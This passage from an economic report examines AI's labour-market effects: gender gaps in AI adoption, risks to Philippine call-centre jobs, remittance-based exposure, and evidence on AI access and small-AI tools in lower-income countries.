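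The gender gap in AI use at work is better documented, but the most detailed data are from 2024. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used generative AI for their jobs. When Henseke compared men and women with similar education and seniority, the gap grew from 4.3 percentage points to 5.6, because women's qualifications alone would predict more AI use than men's. The gap was still 4.0 points after he also accounted for occupation, tasks, industry and size of workplace.

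The gap was widest in the most exposed fifth of occupations, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation. There was no detectable gap in the least exposed fifth, where hardly anyone used AI. In the middle three fifths, the estimated gap was about 2 to 4 points, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was larger than in the least exposed fifth. Henseke cites an earlier study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a larger gap of 16 percentage points in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. That gap persisted among colleagues at the same workplace who did similar tasks.

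These gaps may have shrunk since. Henseke notes that *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between women and men by late 2025. If the gaps have shrunk, women may simply have started later than men.

Unequal access is probably not the main reason women use generative AI less than men. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, found that a gap remained even when women and men had the same chance to try the technology. In Kenya, more than 17,000 adults were offered help getting ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1% less likely to adopt it, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*.

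Lack of training may be a better explanation. In the Danish study, women who did not use ChatGPT were more likely than men to say they needed training first, while men more often cited their employer's restrictions. But digital literacy does not remove the gender gap. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), the widest gap in personal use, 49 points, was among people with high digital literacy who also saw AI as a risk to mental health.

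Rules and social expectations also affect whether women use AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, cites evidence that female students avoid chatbots for fear of seeming to cheat, and use them much more when teachers allow it. Employers could similarly state clearly which uses of AI they permit. The gender gap in Italy was also much larger among older people, which the study links to the demands on women's time over their lives.

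It is unclear how much women have lost by using AI less. The Italian study cites a finding that male academics' publication output rose by 6.4% more than women's after ChatGPT arrived. But chatbots had hardly changed average earnings in Denmark by the end of 2024, so women there who did not use them are unlikely to have missed out on much pay. Using AI also gives clerks limited protection if their employer decides it needs fewer of them.

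### Have women lost more work?

If AI exposure were already costing women more jobs than men, women should be falling further behind in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The researchers behind the ADP payroll study tested this for workers aged 22 to 25. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reported the yearly growth in employment since late 2022:

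| Occupations | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed group | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |

Young women did worse than young men in both groups, and the gap was only slightly larger in the most exposed one. The researchers concluded that the gaps between women and men "are not noticeably correlated with AI exposure". Something other than AI must be slowing young women's employment in jobs that AI hardly affects, and the researchers have not yet identified it.

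The mix of jobs adds to the gap. About 65% of the young women were in the two most exposed groups, against 50.5% of the young men. Lichtenberg attributes most of the overall gap to this difference, but its effect looks smaller in the published figures. Employment grew about 5.5 points a year more slowly in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. If the share of workers in exposed jobs is 14.5 percentage points higher among women, that would reduce their overall growth by roughly 0.8 points a year (0.145 × 5.5), which is less than the 1.4 to 2 points by which women trail men within the groups. The estimate is rough because it leaves out growth in the middle groups.

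If AI caused the decline in exposed entry-level jobs, it has probably hurt young women more than young men, because more young women were looking for that kind of work. Within the same kind of job, it does not seem to have hurt women much more than men.

Women have not always lost jobs where exposure to AI is high. An OECD analysis found that between 2012 and 2022, before generative AI was widely used, women's employment grew more than men's in highly exposed occupations. More recently, Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's adoption of AI and changes in its employment in either Europe or the United States. ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test* reports that American women's employment reached record levels in 2026.

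None of these figures rules out losses among the clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt. A record total can include fewer secretaries and more nurses, just as the employment rate of young women in the 1920s did not show what happened to telephone operators. The payroll comparison by sex covers only people in their early twenties. The estimates for workers over 50 combine women with men, and clerks with well-paid professionals. To find out whether a 58-year-old secretary has lost more than her male colleagues, researchers would have to follow individual clerical workers after they leave their jobs, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for the operators.

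## Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines earns much of its foreign income by answering phones and doing other office work for companies abroad, most of them American. These jobs are at risk as those companies adopt AI, much as robots in American factories reduced Mexican exports. The industry was still growing in 2025, but it now forecasts that employment could fall slightly by 2028.

### The industry and its workers

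The outsourcing industry employed 1.8 million people in the Philippines in 2024, or 3.8% of all workers, according to AMRO, which monitors Asian economies. Its revenue was $38 billion, equivalent to 8.2% of GDP, and it brought in about 64% of the country's earnings from services exports. Only India has a larger industry of this kind.

Contact centres provide 89% of the industry's jobs. Far fewer people work in better-paid specialities such as software or healthcare administration. Contact-centre agents staff support hotlines, help people with technical problems and make sales calls. This kind of work helps explain why Filipino women are more exposed to AI than Filipino men.

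Call-centre agents in the Philippines earn between about $240 and $1,950 a month, compared with an average of roughly $2,870 in American call centres (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). In Davao City, AI was helping agents reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads, but they feared that it would eventually replace them (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*).

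Foreign clients and owners have much of the control over these jobs. About 75% of clients are in the United States and most contact-centre companies are foreign-owned, according to a World Bank case study summarised in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). The World Bank warns that if contact centres rely more on software that foreign companies develop or host, more of the income will leave the country.

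### How many more calls it would take

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an early study of 5,172 call-centre agents, found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15%. The employer introduced the assistant in stages, and a person still dealt with every customer. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, the gain for novices was 34%.

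*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI assistant helped customer service agents work faster and earn higher ratings, and the agents with the lowest ratings beforehand gained most.

Philippine contact centres had 1.68 million workers in 2025. If all of them became 15% more productive, calls would have to grow by 15% to keep employment steady. If the number of calls stayed the same, the centres would need about 1.46 million workers, or 220,000 fewer. If calls grew by 20%, the centres would need about 70,000 more workers than in 2025. At 5% growth a year, calls would take about three years to catch up with a 15% gain in productivity, and companies might hire very few people in the meantime.

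Clients may buy more calls because each one costs less. Suppose that wages are a contact centre's only cost and that it passes all its savings on to clients. The number of agents it needs is then multiplied by

(1 + g)^(ε − 1)

where g is the gain in calls per agent and ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which calls increase when their price falls by 1%. With g at 0.15, employment falls by about 7% if ε is 0.5, stays level if ε is 1, and rises by about 7% if ε is 1.5. In practice, centres also have to pay for the AI and may keep some of the savings as profit, so demand would need to respond more strongly than this.

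Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, believes that as AI lowers the price of call-centre work, demand is rising enough to sustain employment. He wrote on his blog that companies "are buying more of it, not less", and compared call centres to coal in 19th-century Britain, where more efficient steam engines led to greater coal use. His evidence is that employment in the Philippine industry has risen every year since 2016. But most of that growth came before generative AI, so it does not show how much more work clients buy because AI has lowered the price.

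AI can also bring the Philippines work that people in richer countries do now. *Generative AI at Work* found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially those outside the United States. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. This could help Filipino agents compete with Americans, but also help workers in countries where fewer people speak good English compete with Filipinos.

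### When AI answers alone

Since the first study of AI assistants, companies have introduced AI agents that talk to customers and carry out the necessary steps themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested one at Alibaba's online marketplace in August 2024. They randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. In one group, the AI handled simple, standardised chats under the workers' supervision, and the workers handled the rest. Monitoring software alerted them if the AI ran into trouble, and they could also step in unprompted. The other group handled every chat without the AI.

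Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But they gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the AI handled. Supervisors did well when they took over a problem the AI could not solve. They did worse when the software called them in because a customer was already frustrated, and made less effort in those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, though stepping in earlier helped. Workers with the AI also gave more attention to the chats it could not handle, so service became faster overall with no material change in quality.

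Fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the AI, so it could not have replaced many people. However, the experiment took place more than two years ago, and models have improved a lot since then. It also covered only text chats, and results could differ for phone calls.

The growth in calls needed to protect jobs rises quickly as AI handles more of them alone. If a is the share of calls that need no human agent, and g is again the productivity gain on the rest, employment stays level when total calls grow by

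(1 + g)/(1 − a) − 1

| Share of calls AI handles alone | Growth in calls needed to keep employment level (g = 15%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 92% |

Some people in the Philippine industry fear that AI agents could resolve up to 80% of routine queries (Ayeng, 2026, *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns*). If half of all calls were routine, AI would handle 40% of the total, and call volume would have to rise by about two-thirds to leave people with as many calls as before. The table probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the calls left for people would be harder and take longer.

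Slok's comparison with coal also works less well for this kind of AI, because each additional steam engine burned coal, whereas AI could answer the additional calls itself. Human agents would benefit only from growth in the calls that AI cannot handle or that companies prefer to give to people. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky expects some companies to keep human agents even if AI can deal with complex problems, because customers like to feel that someone is paying attention to them.

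Low prices give Filipino agents some protection from replacement by AI. Contact centres took in $33.9 billion in 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). That is about $1,700 a month per worker, a rough guide to what clients pay for an agent. An AI system that did the same work for $2,000 a month would be cheaper than an average American agent but more expensive than a Filipino one. This protection will disappear if the system's price falls below $1,700, and AI of a given ability tends to become cheaper over time.

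New agents stand to gain the most from AI assistants, but they may also be hurt most by AI that works alone, because they often learn on simple calls, which are the easiest to automate. JC Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, warns in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that employers could demand experienced workers while removing the jobs in which people gain experience. He recommends paid apprenticeships.

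### More revenue, fewer new jobs

Contact centres employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, according to the industry, which expected the number to reach 1.73 million in 2026. Revenue grew by nearly 7% in 2025 and employment by about 4%, so revenue per worker rose by around 3%. AI may have contributed, but an ordinary increase in prices could have had the same effect.

In July 2026 the industry association, IBPAP, lowered its expectations for 2028. It had been aiming for 2.5 million jobs across the whole outsourcing industry and now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. Its president, Jack Madrid, described the new strategy as a "shift from capacity to capability", as Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*. The two ends of the range come from two scenarios, which Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills,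 higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) compares with 2025:

| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Jobs | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker rises by 10% to 11% in both scenarios, so the difference of 290,000 jobs comes almost entirely from how much work clients buy. Revenue grows by 25% in the faster scenario but by only 7% in the slower one, where employment falls because revenue grows by less than revenue per worker.

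The lower target is weak evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Punongbayan calculates that employment would have had to grow by about 9.6% a year to reach 2.5 million. Reaching 2.14 million requires about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025. He concludes that the association was partly correcting an overly ambitious target.

Unions say that employment totals hide losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months, usually without pay. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 agents and that Wipro did it to about 400. Workers on floating status are still formally employed, so a headcount could include some who are earning nothing.

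In late November 2026 a workers' group, BPO Employees Solidarity, threatened a national work stoppage over AI and restructuring. Ayeng writes that account closures and restructuring had reportedly affected more than 1,000 permanent employees at another company, TaskUs. The group also alleged demotions, pay cuts and forced transfers. Earlier that month, TaskUs (2026) had announced quarterly revenue above its forecast, so its business as a whole was not doing badly. But its results cover all the countries where it operates and do not show what happened to its Philippine staff.

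The three cases involve about 2,900 workers, far fewer than the 60,000 jobs that contact centres added in 2025. Many other layoffs may never have become public, however, because Philippine companies rarely announce them. It is also unclear how many of the losses were due to AI. Former TTEC employees said they lost their jobs when the American telephone company Verizon ended its contract, and Wipro's suspensions were allegedly for poor performance. A client may end a contract because it has bought an AI system, but it may also have found a cheaper supplier or have fewer customers.

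The national unemployment rate is a poor measure of AI's effect on the industry. Slok points out that it fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, but it was high in 2021 because of the pandemic. The country also has around 47 million workers, so if outsourcing companies dismissed 100,000 people and none found other work, the rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

In the World Bank's case study, published in November 2025, two-thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services said they were actively introducing AI, but only a quarter had noticed a change in the structure of their jobs. Some of the AI systems may have been too new to have had much effect.

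American politics could reduce hiring independently of AI. Members of both parties in Congress support a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposed measures to bring call-centre work back to the United States. Punongbayan thinks clients may already be delaying expansion in the Philippines in case these proposals take effect. If so, researchers who look only at job numbers could mistake an effect of trade policy for an effect of AI.

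### Outsourcing in South Asia

India and its neighbours also sell office work abroad. The World Bank's latest World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that generative AI is reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with links to the global economy. This is what one would expect if clients' decisions abroad mattered more than adoption at home. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to take over outsourced tasks in the Philippines and India.

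The World Bank finds that employment across developing countries as a whole has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, and that ChatGPT has displaced far more work in high-income countries than in developing ones. One possible reason is that companies save more by automating expensive jobs at home than cheap ones abroad. However, employment in these sectors can grow overall even if the firms that depend most on foreign clients cut jobs.

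India may be better placed than the Philippines if clients replace agents with software, because its large software industry could build and run the new systems. The World Bank case study warns that greater reliance on software could move business from the Philippines to established centres of software development. But Indian companies also operate in the Philippines. Wipro is one, and HCLTech recently opened a new site there. If AI cuts jobs at such a site, Filipino workers bear the loss, while some of the savings may go to Indian shareholders.

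### Money that migrants send home

Outsourcing is the Philippines' second-largest source of foreign exchange, after remittances, the money that people working abroad send to their families. Remittances can make a country vulnerable to AI even if few of its own people do office work, because its households depend on wages earned in a country where many people do.

Murugan and colleagues added remittances to their index of national exposure. Tajikistan's direct exposure is only 0.222, lower than in almost four-fifths of countries. But in 2024 it received $6.8 billion in remittances, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. Most of the money came from Russia, which has an exposure score of 0.298, and the researchers estimate that this share equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, about the 75th percentile for direct exposure.

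The 37% is approximate because it combines total remittances in 2024 with Russia's share in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that share is an estimate based on where migrants live. The adjusted score of 0.300 may also be too high. If remittances equal 47.9% of GDP, they make up about a third of GDP and remittances combined. Weighting the exposure of the countries that send the money (about 0.30) by one third and Tajikistan's own score by two thirds gives only about 0.25.

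Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador depend on the United States in a similar way. Remittances equal about 25% of their GDP, and more than 80% of them come from the United States. If migrants there sent home 10% less, the three countries would lose income worth about 2% of GDP. The same reduction in remittances from Russia would cost Tajikistan nearly 4% of GDP. Murugan and colleagues found that counting remittances increased estimated exposure in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP.

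The adjusted index gives migrants the average exposure of the country where they work, which is probably too high for many of them. Russia and the United States score highly because of their office workers, while many Tajik and Central American migrants work on building sites, in kitchens or as cleaners. AI could still reduce these migrants' earnings if displaced office workers spent less or competed for manual jobs, or increase them if a richer population spent more on building and care. If earnings fell, families in Tajikistan or Honduras would lose income and have no claim to unemployment benefits in the country where it was earned.

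## Access to AI and its benefits in lower-income countries

Families in the Philippines or Tajikistan could lose income when companies abroad adopt AI. But to gain much from AI, people in lower-income countries have to use it themselves, which takes a device, a connection and work that AI can help with. Some economists therefore expect poorer countries to get the disruption first and the benefits later, if at all. The evidence partly supports this. People in poor countries use AI far less than people in rich ones, and access alone does not always help them. However, few of their jobs are at risk so far, and some cheap AI tools designed for poor places have worked well.

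### Jobs AI could take over and jobs it could help

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues sorted jobs in 135 countries by each occupation's average AI exposure score and by how much the scores of its tasks vary. Almost all of a data-entry clerk's tasks score highly, so AI could take over most of the job. An office manager's tasks vary more in their scores, because AI can draft letters but someone still has to settle disputes between colleagues. They treat jobs like the clerk's as at risk of automation and jobs like the manager's as ones that AI could make more productive. They cite Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found in American data that demand for labour fell with workers' average exposure and rose with the variation in exposure between their tasks.

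On this basis, poorer countries have much less to lose than rich ones and almost as much to gain, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026):

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Jobs AI could help for each job at risk | 3.6 | 1.3 |

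The first row differs so much because rich countries employ more clerks and office professionals. The second row hardly differs because shop assistants, drivers and managers work everywhere, and AI could help with parts of their work.

In the poorest countries, less than 3% of jobs are at risk, but these are often among the best available, in offices and formal businesses. In Senegal, for instance, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs exposed to AI in either way, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Job losses would therefore fall on a small middle class, in countries whose governments have little money to support people who lose work.

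### Who is online

Because workers need an internet connection to use AI tools, Gmyrek and colleagues combined their exposure scores with data on internet access in about 50 countries, which have 43% of the world's workers. They used survey data on internet access for 32 of these countries and estimated it with a statistical model for the rest.

AI could make 441.8 million jobs more productive in the countries studied, but the people in 66.9 million of those jobs (15%) have no internet access. This lack of access is concentrated in the poorest countries, where it is severe. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so just 1.2% of workers have both an exposed job and internet access. Shop assistants make up a similar share of employment in Poland (6.7%) and Guinea-Bissau (5.1%), but nearly all of them have internet access in Poland, compared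 with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

People whose jobs AI could take over are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13% of university-educated workers have such jobs, and 72% of those workers are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor internet access will delay the benefits of AI but will not protect these office workers from it.

This forecast is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it because they show who is connected at one moment, not which effects come first. The surveys also measure internet access at home or in private life, while the decision to automate a job is made by an employer, who needs a connection at the office. At best, a clerk's home internet access suggests that the clerk's work is already digital.

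More direct evidence of disruption comes from online freelancing. Gmyrek and colleagues cite Betai and Chen (2025), who studied one of the largest marketplaces, where most clients are in rich countries and most freelancers in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39%, and the value of the contracts by 48%. A few freelancers moved into more complex and valuable work. The World Bank considers the evidence on outsourcing mixed, because some other studies suggest AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. Philippine call centres, for example, were still adding staff in 2025.

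The World Bank reports that job postings in India have fallen for the white-collar occupations most exposed to automation, especially for entry-level jobs. Postings in China fell similarly. Some disruption has therefore begun, but mainly among graduates looking for office work and people who sell services to foreign clients, who together are a minority of workers in these countries.

### The same job title, simpler tasks

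Standard scores probably overstate exposure to AI in poorer countries, where people in the same occupations do fewer analytical tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues drew this conclusion from surveys in 46 countries that asked people, for example, how often they read manuals or reports or need at least half an hour to think through a problem. In rich countries, people in more exposed occupations generally do more of these tasks. In middle-income countries the increase is much smaller, and people in highly exposed jobs do more manual and routine work. A secretary in Accra, for instance, may spend more of the day moving paper files than one in Tokyo.

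They then estimated how an occupation's exposure score relates to workers' reports of computer use, routine manual work, analytical tasks and dealing with people. They used this relationship to predict a score for each occupation in each country from what workers there report. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell sharply in the resulting ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The link between national income and exposure also became stronger.

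The correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. Many of the surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only towns and cities. Their questions also differed from those in rich countries, so the researchers used people's answers about computers to estimate how much analytical or manual work they did. The adjusted scores therefore partly reflect how few people in these countries used a computer at work a decade ago.

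If the scores are too high, poorer countries face less risk from automation than the World Bank's figures suggest, but they also stand to gain less from AI. AI that summarises reports is little help to someone whose job involves few reports. The estimate that AI could help 16.2% of jobs in developing countries is therefore probably too high as well, even before allowing for people who are offline.

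### What people use AI for

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines what people do with AI, whereas exposure scores describe what AI could do. It uses samples of about a million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, each collected in a single week between January 2025 and February 2026. The last three samples can be broken down by country. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task from a list of occupations, and Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. For instance, modifying a computer program takes an estimated 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it.

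Fan and Nguyen wanted to know whether the time saved belongs mostly to well-paid occupations. They ranked nine broad occupational groups in each country by pay and calculated a concentration index:

index = (2/μ) · Σ g · e · (R − ½), where μ = Σ g · e

Here g is a group's share of all the time saved, e is its share of employment, and R is its position on the country's pay ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The index is about 0 if each group saves time in proportion to its size, and close to 1 if only a small group at the top saves any. It can also be negative, down to −1, if the savings go mainly to low-paid work. Fan and Nguyen illustrate it with three occupations of equal size:

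| Occupation | Share of time saved (g) | Share of jobs (e) | Position (R) | g · e · (R − ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | 0.10 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −0.011 |
| Administration | 0.20 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Software | 0.70 | 1/3 | 5/6 | +0.078 |

The last column adds up to 0.067. Since μ is 1/3, this is multiplied by 6, which gives an index of 0.4.

In February 2026 the index was 0.98 in Tanzania and 0.49 in the United States. Fan and Nguyen interpret this as a sign that AI's gains are spread fairly broadly across American occupations but reach only a small professional elite in Tanzania. But professional tasks accounted for 84% of the time saved in the United States too. American professionals hold 23% of jobs, and the middle of their group is 77% of the way up the pay ranking. If every American conversation had been about professional work, the index would have been 2 × (0.77 − 0.5), or about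 0.53, only slightly above the actual 0.49.

Most of the difference between the two countries therefore comes from how many professionals they have, not from how broadly people use AI. Professionals make up less than 5% of workers in Tanzania and are among the highest paid, so the index will almost inevitably be near 1 if people mainly use Claude for professional tasks. The index is still useful for studying inequality because it reflects how few Tanzanians do the kind of work that people use Claude for.

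The trend is towards broader use. Between August and November 2025, the index fell in 32 of 108 countries, and over the next three months it fell in 53 of 110. Worldwide, the share of conversations about software fell, while more were about education, sales and office work. The index fell slightly faster where English is an official language. But these counts include even very small falls, and the trend may partly reflect a change in Claude's customers, who used to include an unusually large share of programmers.

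Relying on one company's data has other drawbacks:

- Claude is not available in China, and the data leave out ChatGPT, Gemini and businesses that connect Claude to their own software.
- The software classifies the task, not the person. If a Tanzanian shopkeeper asks for help with a contract, the time saved may count as a lawyer's.
- To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks that come up only rarely in a country. This makes use look narrower in countries with few conversations. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every conversation that could be counted belonged to a single occupational group.

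Countries differ even more in how much time is saved than in how that time is distributed. Valued at local wages, the time saved was worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones. The total was $2.7 trillion a year, but it could be between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion, depending on assumptions about how many conversations people have with all AI models. The comparison between income groups depends less on those assumptions.

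ChatGPT use shows a similar gap. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with about 5% in middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. These are shares of people already online, so a lack of internet access cannot be the only reason poorer countries use AI less. ChatGPT did reach middle-income countries much faster than earlier technologies did, and they accounted for half of its traffic within six months of its launch.

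### A trial of AI business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people who do get access to it. The trial involved 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could message an AI adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The researchers had instructed it to give advice suited to Kenya, such as raising money through a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of from venture capitalists. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, so that any difference between the groups would not come merely from being offered help.

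The trial ran from May to November 2023. The owners ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and cybercafes, and 80% of them had never used generative AI. The researchers surveyed them three times before they got the adviser or the guide and four times in the two months after, and combined their revenues and profits into one measure of performance.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The 2024 draft estimated an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to +0.16, so a small gain or a small loss is possible. But according to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser caused the half of owners who had been doing worse before the trial to do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The estimated gap between the two groups was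 just over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the draft.

Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

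The opposite happened in the American-run call centre described earlier, where the least experienced agents gained most. An agent there dealt with one customer and one problem at a time, and could often send the assistant's suggested reply unchanged. A shop owner has to decide which problem to work on and which of several reasonable ideas will suit the local market. People who already make good decisions are better at this, and an AI adviser that offers more options may increase their advantage.

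The explanation is less certain than the difference, because the researchers arrived at it by exploring the messages and survey answers afterwards. The follow-up was also short, and advertising might take longer than two months to pay off. The typical owner was 26 and had a university degree, so the results may not apply to older or less educated traders. GPT-4 is also now an old model. A current one could examine a shop's accounts and warn its owner that a price cut would lose money, but researchers would need a new trial to find out whether this would help struggling owners do better.

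Researchers have planned several trials that could help answer this:

- In Uganda, Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala. Half get an AI mentor designed specifically to help them understand their customers and increase demand.
- In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* describes a pilot with 1,200 business owners. It tests spoken training and a voice chatbot meant to help them borrow money and use it well.
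- AEA RCT Registry's *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) lists a trial that teaches owners about generative AI and basic business practices in a short online course.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, has offered AI to people with much less money than the Kenyan business owners. It gave access to a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp to 832 people in rural Rwanda who were each receiving about $1,000. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that the recipients sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, or roughly one per person each week. They asked about business, market prices, sick children and troubled marriages, often late at night when no clinic or office was open.

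In GiveDirectly's chatbot pilot in rural Rwanda, people clearly wanted someone they could ask questions, but the chatbot often served them badly. Its Kinyarwanda was unreliable, voice messages worked poorly for people who could not read well, and it had much less information about their villages than about the capital. Many participants had not owned a smartphone before the pilot. GiveDirectly did not measure whether the chatbot made anyone better off, and plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot.

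### Small AI

The optimistic case relies more on "small AI" than on general chatbots. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. The model may be small enough to work offline on a phone, or it may be a large model in a data centre that people reach by text message or voice call from a basic phone.

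An AI tool that needs only a text message can reach many places in poor countries that a web-based chatbot cannot. About 2.2 billion people are offline, and many more people in low-income countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection.

One of the most promising results comes from schools in Ghana, where pupils practised mathematics with Rori, an AI tutor that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. In a study by Henkel and colleagues (2024) cited by the World Bank, pupils had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. They gained nearly an extra year's worth of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. A year's worth of learning represents less knowledge where pupils normally learn little in a year, but this is still a large effect for about 35 hours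 of practice and very little money.

Results in health and farming are also encouraging. In a randomised trial at 40 health facilities in Kenya, mothers who used a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped small farmers decide how much to invest in the coming season. Some increased their spending by as much as a third, while others cut back and saved up to $560.

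These tools probably work better than the Kenyan business adviser because they leave less to the user's judgement. The adviser left people who were already struggling to choose between several plausible plans. A mathematics tutor can check whether a pupil's answer is right and set another problem, and a weather forecast replaces an uncertain guess with a better one.

The best argument for small AI is that poor countries have too few teachers, doctors and farm advisers, and training more takes decades. The World Bank suggests that AI could let countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But a successful pilot is weak evidence that a tool will work when a government adopts it nationally, and most tools have not been tested well. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

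Some tools have also failed when moved to a new setting. In Nigeria, an AI medical assistant trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another system, which checks for diabetic eye damage, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. To adapt a model, a country needs local data and people who notice such mistakes.

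### Will poor countries catch up more slowly?

AI can make poorer countries richer and still slow their progress towards the living standards of rich ones. At current rates of adoption, and with the jobs people now do, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It also gives estimates of potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, in the most optimistic scenario for the 2020s:

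| | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth without the boost from AI | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Annual growth with it | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Extra output if the boost lasted ten years | 26% | 8% |

Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3. With the smaller lead, their total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25. Incomes per person would converge even more slowly, because populations are growing faster in many developing countries. The 2020s are more than half over, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two groups than as a forecast.

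In this scenario, the benefits to poorer countries are modest. An economy 8% larger after ten years would matter a great deal to people in Mali or Tanzania, but it is far less than a century's progress in a decade. Averages for groups of countries also hide large differences. China and Malaysia export AI hardware, so they could benefit from spending on data centres in other countries. Most low-income countries have no such industry, and some of what their people pay for AI goes to foreign owners of chips and models.

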